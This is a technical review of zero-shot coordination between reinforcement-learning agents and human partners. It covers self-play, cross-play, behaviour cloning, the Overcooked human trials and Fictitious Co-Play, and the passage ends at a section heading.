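# Zero-shot coordination with human partners: simulated partners, generative partner models and the evidence from trials with people

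## The problem of working with a stranger, and how it is studied

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an AI agent that can share a task with a partner it has not practiced with or made any agreement with beforehand. The partner may be another program or a person. The problem belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many of the experiments with human partners use one simple cooking game, Overcooked. Such an agent needs more than skill at the task, because an agent that does a job almost perfectly with the partner it trained with can still fail with someone who does the same job in a different order.

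### The formal setting

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, write the problem down as a two-player Markov game. At each step the game is in a state s, which in a kitchen would record where both cooks stand, what they carry and what is in the pots. One player chooses an action a from a set A while the other chooses an action b from a set B. Both receive the same reward r(s, a, b), and a transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed. If π is one player's policy and μ the other's, their joint score is the expected sum of rewards over an episode:

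J(π, μ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A designer who controls both players aims to find the pair of policies with the highest J. When the second player is a person, the designer controls only π and does not know μ. Liang and colleagues observe that the Markov game alone does not define a clear objective in this case. The designer therefore has to make assumptions about who the partner might be.

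The simplest assumption is that the partner will be just like the agent. In self-play, a policy trains with a copy of itself to maximise J(π, π). This has produced superhuman play in chess, Go and poker. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that all optimal policies are interchangeable in two-player games of pure conflict, so it does not matter which one training finds. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give another reason in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst its opponent can do and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative tree, the agent counts on its partner for a payoff of 8, but both get 1, the worst outcome available, when the partner blunders.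 An opponent's mistakes can only help the agent, while a partner's mistakes lower its score, especially when it has planned on perfect play.

Cross-play is the score of a policy with a partner it did not train with. The gap between self-play and cross-play is often due to conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to share a task, and it succeeds only if both partners follow it. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), *ConventionPlay*, give the example of driving on the right, which lets two cars pass safely without either driver knowing where the other is going. They also allow for some conventions to be better than others, which matters when one partner could lead the other to a better one. To find the conventions in a set of policies, they compute a cross-play matrix, whose cell in row i and column j holds the score of policy i with policy j. If scores are high on the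 diagonal and low everywhere else, each policy has its own convention.

### A game with two letters

Suppose two players each choose A or B and score 1 if the letters match and 0 if they do not. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both perfect conventions, and the rules favour neither. An independent self-play run settles on one of them at random and from then on scores 1 with its copy. Policies from separate runs match half the time, so cross-play averages 0.5, the same as choosing at random. Treutlein and colleagues describe the same problem with robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right, where robots from different training runs crash half the time.

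Suppose the game now lasts ten rounds, each player can see the other's earlier choices, and the agent's partner plays the same letter every round, equally likely to be A or B. The agent cannot know the letter in the first round, so its expected score there is 0.5. If it then copies the partner's last move, it matches in all nine remaining rounds and averages (0.5 + 9)/10 = 0.95. No policy can average more, so copying is a best response to this pair of possible partners. A best response is a policy that scores highest with a given partner or set of partners.

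Two other agents also average 0.95. One notes the partner's first letter and plays it for the rest of the game. The other copies the partner's last move until the partner changes letter, and from then on plays the opposite of the partner's last move. The partners in training, "always A" and "always B", never change letter, so training does not shape what an agent does after a change and does not favour any of the three. The three agents score differently with a partner who alternates between A and B. The table gives average scores per round over ten rounds; every agent except the first picks its opening letter at random.

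| Agent | Partner keeps one letter | Partner alternates | Partner is a copy of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Copies the partner's last move | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Keeps to the partner's first letter | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Copies until the partner changes letter, then plays the opposite of the partner's last move | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Repeats its own letter after a match, picks at random after a miss | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

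An agent can therefore be optimal with every partner it trained with and still do far worse than chance with a new one. Anyone who had seen the alternating partner before would score 0.95 with it, so the partner itself is not difficult.

### Two problems under one name

Two copying agents do badly together if their opening letters differ, because each keeps switching to the other's letter and they never match. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which of two research problems one is studying.

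The older of them is ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that could collaborate with unknown teammates on tasks to which all of them can contribute. One of their examples is a footballer who joins a pick-up game in a foreign country without speaking the language and works out where she fits in by watching. Their test starts from a pool of possible teammates. The tester draws a team that can do the task to some minimum standard, replaces a random member with the agent and records the score. Of two agents, the one with the higher total over many draws is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool only. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the problem. There is no coordination beforehand; the agent cannot rewrite its teammates' policies,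 although its actions may influence them; and everyone shares a common objective, even if some have further aims of their own. According to Stone and colleagues, if a teammate plays a fixed strategy, the agent should learn it and play the best response. By this standard, the copying agent succeeds whenever all the partners in the pool keep to one letter.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) considered several designers who each train an agent for the same game but cannot coordinate on the strategies their agents learn. They asked which learning method the designers should all adopt so that their agents work well together when they meet. This is zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, where the partner has also been trained to be compatible with strangers.

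Their lever game shows how the two problems differ. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give 1 point and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play always settles on a 1-point lever, but the nine have no labels that both designers share, so agents from separate runs choose the same one with probability 1/9, for an expected score of about 0.11. The 0.9-point lever is the only one with its value, so two independent designers can both identify it and score 0.9. Treutlein and colleagues note that an ad hoc agent's best response to a pool of self-play agents is instead to pick one of the nine 1-point levers, because every agent in the pool does so, even though the expected score is only about 0.11.

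Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains a policy with a copy of itself under a random relabelling of whatever is symmetric in the game. It maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)), the expected score of policy π with its relabelled copy φ(π), over all symmetries φ. They tried it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can score at most 25. Twelve self-play policies averaged 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 with one another. Other-play raised the average between different policies to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the policies were also trained to predict which cards are playable. In a small trial, 20 members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

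Treutlein and colleagues found a difficulty specific to the strict problem in a two-round matching game. Players who match in the first round can both repeat their choices in the second, or both switch. Either rule is optimal under other-play, but a player who repeats never matches one who switches. Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule that picks consistently among the tied solutions, and proved the result optimal for a formal version of the problem. They then concluded that the formal version must be wrong, because zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

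Work with human partners mostly uses "zero-shot coordination" more loosely, to mean coordination with someone the agent never met in training. A person is not the output of an agreed learning method. Sriraman and colleagues argue that even where symmetry singles out one solution, people do not always converge on it and instead settle on habits from their own past. Strict methods can then do harm. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that they avoid specialised conventions by design and fail with partners who use them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), and Liang and colleagues treat ad hoc team play and zero-shot coordination as two names for one problem. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards. Although usage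 is inconsistent, the practical question for human partners is close to Stone's, with people as the pool of possible partners.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often still report a measure from the strict problem, inter-seed cross-play, which is cross-play between policies made by the same method in independent runs. Hu and colleagues call cross-play a cheap proxy, because a method whose own runs cannot work together is unlikely to produce policies that work with people. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, describe a high score as necessary for zero-shot coordination but not sufficient. In the two-letter game, for example, a method whose runs all settle on A has perfect inter-seed cross-play but scores nothing with a person who always plays B. It is doubtful that a high score is even necessary for zero-shot coordination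 in the looser sense, because copying agents score 0.50 with one another but 0.95 with anyone who keeps to one letter. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) leaves it to a planned study to test whether rankings by cross-play hold up with human partners.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built the standard test, a simplified version of a commercial video game, for an experiment that paired trained agents with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. At each time step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the tile in front, which picks something up or puts something down depending on the tile. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served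 earns both players 20 points. A cook or a counter tile can hold only one item at a time. Strouse and colleagues use the same recipe with tomatoes instead of onions.

Both players can see the whole kitchen, and the only thing hidden from each is what the other intends to do next. This matters because they must keep out of each other's path and divide the work.

The five original kitchens mix these demands differently. Cramped Room is a single tight space where the main problem is avoiding collisions. Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook in a separate room. In one room the ingredients are far from the pots and the serving area is close, and in the other it is the reverse, so the pair does best if each cook takes the nearer half of the job. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks block each other unless they walk in the same direction, so it poses roughly the same problem as the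 two-letter game. In Forced Coordination, one cook can reach only the ingredients and dishes and the other only the pots and the serving area, so neither can serve anything alone.

Counter Circuit, the fifth layout, is a loop around a long central counter. Either cook can make soup alone by walking all the way round, but if both do this they must agree on a direction, as in the ring. They can also pass ingredients across the counter, which saves most of the walking. Strouse and colleagues consider this the better plan, though Carroll and colleagues call it non-obvious. If one cook puts onions on the counter while the other is busy carrying onions round the loop, the first has wasted the trip and may also be in the way. The scores are consistent with this difficulty. In *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a harder successor to the game, ten independently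 trained self-play agents averaged 259 points with themselves and 257 with each other in Cramped Room. In Counter Circuit they averaged 163 and 59, or about eight soups against three.

### The standard recipe

Most attempts to train an agent for human partners have two steps. The first is to make simulated partners, policies that stand in for people during training. They can come from independent self-play runs, for example, or from behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of a policy that predicts the actions recorded in human play. Together they form the partner population, μ₁ to μₘ. The second step is to train the cooperator, the agent meant to work with new partners, as a best response to that population. It is the policy π that maximises

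(1/m) · [J(π, μ₁) + J(π, μ₂) + … + J(π, μₘ)]

For each episode, the training program draws a partner at random, has it play with the cooperator, and updates only the cooperator. Strouse and colleagues stress that the partners stay frozen, because the cooperator must then adapt to them and cannot train them into its own habits.

Freezing a partner also simplifies the mathematics, because once μ is fixed, the partner can be treated as part of the kitchen's dynamics. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ after the cooperator's action a is the sum, over every action b the partner might take, of μ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), and the reward is averaged over b in the same way. This leaves a single-agent problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle, except that the cooperator does not know which partner it has drawn. It has to work this out from the partner's behaviour, so designers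 such as Sriraman and colleagues give it a network with memory. In the two-letter game, a specialist who knew that the partner always plays A would score 1, while the copying agent scores 0.05 less because it first has to learn the letter.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes this recipe as still a dominant approach. Its weakness is that the second step averages only over the partners made in the first. A person who plays unlike anyone in that population is like the alternating partner above, and the cooperator's training score does not indicate how well the two will coordinate. Chirra and colleagues consider it still unclear how to construct a population that captures the full range of behaviour an agent will meet.

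Sriraman and colleagues raise another objection, which adding more partners of the same kind would not resolve. In the usual population, each partner follows one fixed convention and leaves the cooperator to adapt. The cooperator learns to defer even when the partner's convention is poor, because it has never trained with a partner that could be influenced to adopt a better one.

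## The 2019 Overcooked experiment: self-play agents meet people

Carroll and colleagues argued that self-play had succeeded against human experts because the games were competitive, and predicted that agents trained the same way would do badly with a human partner. They also predicted that training with a model of human play would help.

The argument behind their two decision trees can be put generally. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play aims at a minimax policy π\*, which guarantees a certain score v:

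J(π\*, μ) ≥ v for every opponent μ

Training only approximates such a policy, but the closer it gets, the less an unfamiliar opponent can hurt. In a cooperative game, self-play aims instead at the pair of policies (π\*, μ\*) with the highest joint score, and the inequality is reversed:

J(π\*, μ) ≤ J(π\*, μ\*) for every partner μ

The agent can now score at most what it scores in self-play, and its score with a new partner can fall to zero. Self-play agents had also done well on mixed teams with people in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suspected that these teams won through the agents' individual skill, with little help from coordination.

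One of the paper's Overcooked examples shows how the failure happens. One pot holds a finished soup and another still needs onions. Given where the two cooks stand, the person should add an onion and the agent should dish up the soup, but the person sets off to fetch a dish. An agent that assumes an optimal partner predicts that the person will turn round for the onion, so it keeps walking towards a dish, and both cooks are then fetching dishes for the same soup.

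### Recording people and cloning them

Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of people playing together for about 1,200 time steps per game. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 joint games per kitchen. This filter removed the weakest pairs from the data used to train the models of human play.

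They then split each joint game into two single-player records, each a list of states s and the actions a that the player took in them. Behaviour cloning fits a policy μ to N such examples by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) · [log μ(a₁ | s₁) + log μ(a₂ | s₂) + … + log μ(a_N | s_N)]

The loss is low when the policy assigns high probability to the actions the players took. The policy was a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. Because there were so few games to learn from, Carroll and colleagues described each state with 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the relative positions of the other cook, the nearest onion and the pots. The network's input included only the current state, not earlier ones.

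For each kitchen, the researchers randomly split the games people had played together into two groups and trained a separate model on each to imitate the players. They used one model, the clone, as the simulated partner when training agents, and the other, the human proxy, only to score them. They trained five versions of each model and chose one clone and one proxy by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher, since a real person should outperform an imitation.

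The cloned-partner agent, which later papers call PPO-BC or BCP, follows the standard recipe with a population of one. It learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with the frozen clone as its partner. When Carroll and colleagues trained the agent with the clone from the start, it often learned to stand back and let a competent clone earn the reward. In four kitchens they therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. This was unnecessary in the Forced Coordination kitchen, because neither cook can serve anything there without the other.

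### Scores with the human proxy

The main baselines were a self-play agent and an agent from population-based training, which trained three agents in all pairings and periodically replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best. Carroll and colleagues also tested the clone itself as a cooperator. To estimate the best possible score, they trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the proxy. Each agent played 400-step games with the proxy.

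The scores were plotted as bar charts, which show their order more reliably than their exact values. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with partners trained the same way, but much worse with the proxy, and struggled to match even the clone's score with it. The cloned-partner agent beat both with the proxy and came closer to the gold standard. This broad pattern held across the five kitchens, though in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination the scores also depended on which cook the agent controlled.

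The gold standard helps to separate two reasons for the drop. Even the gold-standard agent scored less with the proxy than self-play agents scored with themselves, because the proxy's mistakes limit what any partner can achieve. The rest of the drop, from the gold standard to the self-play agent's score with the proxy, occurs because the self-play agent's way of playing doesn't suit its partner.

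Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with planners, which use the rules of the game to search for good actions and need no training. One planner computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, carried out its first action, observed its partner's action and then planned again. This was computationally feasible in only two kitchens. The planner beat the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell sharply with the proxy, largely because its plans relied on both cooks moving optimally and the proxy was much slower. A planner with access to the proxy's policy did much better.

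A third planner used the clone to predict the proxy, as the cloned-partner agent had in effect learned to do, but often scored little or nothing. Carroll and colleagues had made every policy deterministic to keep the search manageable, and the pair fell into loops that lasted for the rest of the game. They wrote in their published abstract that planning supported their conclusion only when the planner had the exact model of its partner. Planning with a slightly wrong model of a person could work worse than assuming that the person played optimally.

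### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants and gave each the same partner in all five kitchens: the self-play agent, the population-trained agent or the cloned-partner agent. The table shows the results and the quality of the clone for each kitchen.

| Kitchen | Joint games kept | Approximate minimum score to be kept | Clone playing with itself | Cloned-partner agent with people |
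|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | 220 | Similar to an average person | Beat both rivals |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | 280 | Similar to an average person | Beat both rivals from one of the two starting positions |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | 150 | Similar to an average person | Beat both rivals |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | 160 | Much worse | About level with the better rival |
| Counter Circuit | 15 | 180 | Much worse | About level with the better rival |

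Where the clone was good and training went well, the cloned-partner agent and a person outscored two people playing together. In the other starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, training had gone badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. In the last two kitchens, the clone was a very poor model of a person, so the agent had trained with a partner unlike the people it later played with. Counter Circuit, where coordination matters most, was therefore one of the kitchens where the method helped least.

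Across all kitchens, the cloned-partner agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). This result depends partly on which games are counted. Many participants made no effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. Carroll and colleagues excluded these games and some broken ones, 41 in total. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was just short of significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them is defensible because the problem assumes that both players want to serve the soup, but the researchers chose which games to exclude by inspecting them afterwards.

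In the paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer pointed out that the error bars were clearly separate in only two of the kitchens. Another asked about learning effects, because people had played the kitchens in a fixed order during the recordings. The user study kept that order, so differences between kitchens may partly reflect practice.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues guessed that this was because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even with someone standing in the way. Unlike the proxy, a person could learn to step aside, and this kind of learning helps a rigid agent most. The comparison between people and the proxy is also slightly uneven, because Carroll and colleagues improved the agents' training settings after the user study and updated only the simulated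 results.

Play in two of the kitchen layouts suggests why the cloned-partner agent did better. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot. While the person was filling the bottom pot, they waited for the person to serve the soup from the top one. The cloned-partner agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents stuck to one direction for each part of the job and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The cloned-partner agent took the shorter path when carrying a dish to a finished soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

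Strouse and colleagues later repeated the comparison with their own implementation and 114 people, each of whom played with agents from every method. The cloned-partner agent again beat the self-play agent (p < 0.001), which makes this part of the 2019 result fairly secure.

### Did the clone need to be human?

The experiment does not show why training with the clone helped. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent and leads its partner into a wider range of situations, so perhaps any sufficiently erratic partner would have worked. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training is supposed to produce more robust agents, but its agents had the same trouble with people. Planners that could act sensibly in any state also did badly when they assumed an optimal partner.

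The first reason is weak because, as Strouse and colleagues suggest, a population of three may have been too small to stay diverse. They trained 32 agents together, and those agents served about as many soups with people as the cloned-partner agent did, although participants preferred the cloned-partner agent. The results with the planners are better evidence that wrong assumptions about a partner are enough to harm performance, but they do not show that the right assumptions must come from recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues claim that human data is unnecessary if the simulated partners are varied enough.

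### The limits of one clone

A single clone blends the people it imitates. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the policy that minimises the cloning loss is

μ(a | s) = w₁(s) · μ₁(a | s) + w₂(s) · μ₂(a | s) + …

where μᵢ is the policy of player i and wᵢ(s) is the share of recorded visits to state s that came from that player. Take the two-letter game, and suppose that half the recorded people always play A and half always play B. A clone without memory picks a letter at random every round, which none of these people ever did. Every possible agent scores 0.5 with such a clone, so training gives the cooperator no reason to learn to copy its partner. With the people in the recordings, copying would have scored 0.95.

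The blending is milder in a kitchen because a cook's position and the item they are holding reveal part of their plan. The route-following in Coordination Ring shows that an agent can still learn some flexibility from a clone. But when Liang and colleagues compared a clone's games with the human recordings, the clone reproduced only some of the players' patterns of behaviour.

Cloning also fails in situations the recordings don't cover, because the loss measures the clone's predictions only in states that two people reached. One wrong step can take the clone into such a situation, where its next action is a guess that may lead it further astray. The 2019 clones sometimes repeated one action indefinitely, for instance when two of them kept walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. They also warned that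 reinforcement learning will exploit the clone's errors, since it reinforces whatever earns reward with the clone, including behaviour that would not work with a person. Among other remedies, they proposed repeatedly recording people playing with the latest version of the agent and retraining the clone on those games.

More data would ease both problems, but little was available. The clone and the proxy for each kitchen shared about 36,000 single-player steps, while the cooperator trained for millions. Strouse and colleagues had still fewer recordings, and their clones were also weaker in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. No amount of data would make this kind of clone learn during a game as people do, so the cooperator cannot learn from it that a partner might adapt.

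A good average score can hide these weaknesses. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote small tests in which the sensible action is obvious, such as carrying on normally when there are unusually many objects on the counters, or taking over when the partner stops moving. None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning model scored 86% on the tests with unusual kitchen states and 95% on tests that involved awkward partners but required no memory. When training games started from states in the human recordings, the agents did better on the tests but their average reward fell. The team had first tried to measure robustness with real people, but players differed so much that a clear answer would have needed a huge sample.

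### Why the proxy favours agents trained with a clone

The clone and the proxy learned from different games but were otherwise built almost identically, with the same pool of players, filter, network, features and rule for getting unstuck. An agent trained with the clone can therefore pick up habits that work with the proxy for reasons unrelated to how people play. For example, it might learn to wait for the random step that frees a stuck partner. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that their clone was very likely closer to the proxy than to a real person.

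Liang and colleagues say that agents trained with a clone "can easily exploit this metric", and they left these agents out of their main comparison of scores with the proxy. In a supplementary test in Counter Circuit, their own best method's final score with the proxy was no higher than that of the agent trained with a clone, though it scored clearly higher with people.

Strouse and colleagues' agent, which trained without human data, beat the cloned-partner agent even when each was paired with a proxy. This result is informative because testing with a proxy gives the cloned-partner agent an advantage. When a cloned-partner agent wins such a test, we cannot tell from the score alone how much of its lead would remain with people. The proxy is fairer for comparing two methods that both train without a clone, but it still cannot adapt to either agent as a person would.

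Proxies remain common because testing with them takes fewer resources than testing with people. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) reported a 37.6% improvement over the previous best method in Overcooked, using a clone of the 2019 players in place of people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports scores with both proxies and 40 human participants. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the 2019 recordings and sets aside 30% of them for the proxy, which leaves five games in most kitchens and three in Forced Coordination.

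## Fictitious Co-Play: a population of partners and no human data

Strouse and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, wanted to do better than the cloned-partner agent without recording human games, which is expensive and can raise privacy concerns. They argued that a cooperator mainly needs variety in its training partners. If the partners differ enough from one another, a person's behaviour should fall within the range the cooperator can already handle. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, an overview of the DeepMind team's research, also stress that the method avoids the cost of human data.

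### Building the partners

Strouse and colleagues named the method Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) after fictitious self-play, in which a competitive agent trains with past versions of its opponents. It works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each in its own run. The runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the neural network.
2. Save a checkpoint, a frozen copy of the agent, every 10 million steps. A run lasts a billion steps, so it produces 100 checkpoints.
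3. Keep three checkpoints from each run: the first, which is an untrained network; the last; and the one whose reward is closest to half that of the last.
4. Train the cooperator as a best response to these 96 frozen partners, following the standard recipe.

Since every partner is equally likely in each game, a third of the training games are with one that has learned nothing.

The seeds are meant to supply a variety of conventions, since independent self-play runs can settle on different ones. A cooperator that trains with all the finished agents has to work out which convention its current partner follows. Population play lacks this variety because its agents all train with one another, which pushes them towards playing alike.

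The checkpoints supply partners of different skill levels. The last one represents an expert, the half-trained one an average player and the untrained one a beginner. Using them requires no extra training, since every run passes through these stages.

The cooperator's network had a memory, and one agent learned all five kitchens, whereas Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each.

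### Tests with simulated partners

Strouse and colleagues compared the FCP agent with a self-play agent, agents from a population of 32 that trained together, and a cloned-partner agent. All used the same learning algorithm and network, so only their training partners differed. The test partners were a human proxy, 60 self-play agents that varied in seed, network design and training time, and a group of untrained agents. The FCP agent served the most soups with each group in every kitchen. But the self-play and untrained test partners were produced in much the same way as the FCP agent's own training partners, so only the result with the proxy is useful evidence about how it would play with people.

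The team also changed the partner population to see which kind of variety mattered. One version kept only the fully trained agents. Another varied the partners' networks, so that only some had memory and some were much wider than others. The table shows the average number of soups per 540-step game.

| Test partner | Full method | No earlier checkpoints | Varied networks added | Varied networks, no earlier checkpoints |
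|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints cut the score with the proxy by more than half. Varying the networks recovered some of that loss but did not raise the score when the checkpoints were present.

The number of runs mattered less. The full method's score with the proxy rose from 8.4 soups with 4 runs to 9.1 with 8, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32, then levelled off, at 10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128. Four runs with their checkpoints make only 12 partners, yet a cooperator trained with those 12 scored far higher than one trained with 32 fully trained agents (8.4 against 4.7). On this test, most of the benefit came from including weak partners, and much less from including many conventions.

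### The trial with 114 people

The participants, recruited online in the United States, first read the instructions and made a soup alone. Each then played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, never with the same agent twice in one kitchen. The order of kitchens and agents was random, unlike the fixed order in the 2019 study. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly, on a five-point scale. They earned 10 cents for each soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 67 soups per person, or a little over three per game across all the agents.

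Strouse and colleagues plotted each agent's scores as bar charts and reported the statistical comparisons as numbers. In the table, t is the FCP agent's advantage divided by its standard error, so it measures how clearly that advantage stands out from chance, not how many soups it amounts to.

| FCP agent compared with | Soups served | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | t = 12.3, p < 0.001 | t = 4.9, p < 0.001 |
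| Population-play agent | t = 8.2, p < 0.001 | t = 2.5, p = 0.011 |
| Cloned-partner agent | t = 7.8, p < 0.001 | t = 2.0, p = 0.047 |
| FCP agent without earlier checkpoints | t = 14.4, p < 0.001 | t = 3.0, p = 0.003 |

The FCP agent's overall advantage in soups is clear, and in each kitchen it did about as well as its best rival or better. Participants' preferences are less clear. The paper's abstract describes a strong preference for the FCP agent over all the baselines, but the preference over the cloned-partner agent only just reached significance. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes preferred other agents.

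The recorded games suggest some reasons for the higher scores. The FCP agent moved about 35% of the time, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. It also used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. People moved surprisingly little. Self-play and population play do not prepare an agent for a partner who often stands still, but training with the untrained checkpoints may well do so. If this is why the checkpoints helped, the agent learned to manage with very little help, which is a narrower skill than adapting to beginners.

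The trial shows that training with a varied artificial population can work better than training with one clone built from very few recordings. It leaves open whether human data could add anything, because the cloned-partner agent had a single partner and the FCP agent had 96. Strouse and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches, and noted that Knott and colleagues had made agents more robust by training them with several clones.

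In the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #169* (2021), Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2019 experiment, compared training an agent for the actual task, here playing with people, with training it for a broader task that one hopes includes it. The broader training had worked better this time, but Shah noted that an FCP agent will not learn the quirks of human play, which an agent trained with a human model could in theory exploit to work more efficiently. He also thought that one could train broadly first and then fine-tune on the actual task. In Liang and colleagues' later trial with 80 people, however, FCP scored lowest of the methods tested in Counter Circuit.

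### Is a half-trained agent like a beginner?

A half-trained agent and a human beginner may serve equally few soups for different reasons. The person has read the instructions and understands the whole task, but may be slow, press the wrong key or fail to notice a finished soup. The agent may, for example, fill pots efficiently but wander about once the soup is ready, because its training stopped before it learned to fetch a dish. Unlike a frozen checkpoint, a person can also improve during the game.

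Chess allows a direct test of whether an engine stopped early in self-play plays like a weak person, because there are huge numbers of recorded games by players of known strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) took versions of Leela, a chess engine that learns by self-play, from different points in its training and measured how often each chose the move a person had made in the same position. The weakest version did best on the lowest-rated players in the test, but even there it matched only 26.3% of moves. A much stronger version matched about 40% at every level, so it was better at predicting even the lowest-rated players. Stopping self-play early had made the engine weaker without making it err as weak players do. Models trained on human games reached between 50.8% and 52.9%, and each did best on players close to the level it had trained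 on. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which also used a model trained on human games, later matched the strength of players across a wide range of ratings to within 49 rating points on average.

Human errors in Overcooked are also systematic. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who has walked to work by the same longer route four days running. A model that treats each departure from the best route as an independent slip still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day. In recordings from three Overcooked kitchens, people likewise repeated the same poor choice when they returned to the same situation. Neither a self-play policy nor a model of a good player who makes random slips predicted their actions better than chance. A model built on the assumption that each person keeps to one imperfect policy, which it inferred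 during the game, did nearly as well as a behaviour clone.

A cooperator can learn to work around a partner's habit after seeing it a few times. An untrained partner offers little practice at this because its actions are close to random. A half-trained partner has habits because its weights are frozen, but they come from the order in which the network happened to learn the task.

Checkpoints can still be useful, because a cooperator can benefit from a rough estimate of how much its partner will get done even if it cannot predict each mistake. There is some evidence that cooperators learn to make this estimate from checkpoints. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trained a simple classifier to predict from a cooperator's internal state whether its partner was an early, middle or late checkpoint. When the cooperator played with people, the participants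 whom the classifier labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the two were only loosely related. The cooperator also changed its behaviour to suit its partner. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot, but with a poorly trained one it was more likely to walk to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

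Researchers still commonly use training checkpoints to represent partners of different skill levels. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of multi-agent tests, uses one as a "semi-skilled apprentice chef", and *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) takes its less skilled partners from the middle of training.

### Which conventions random seeds find

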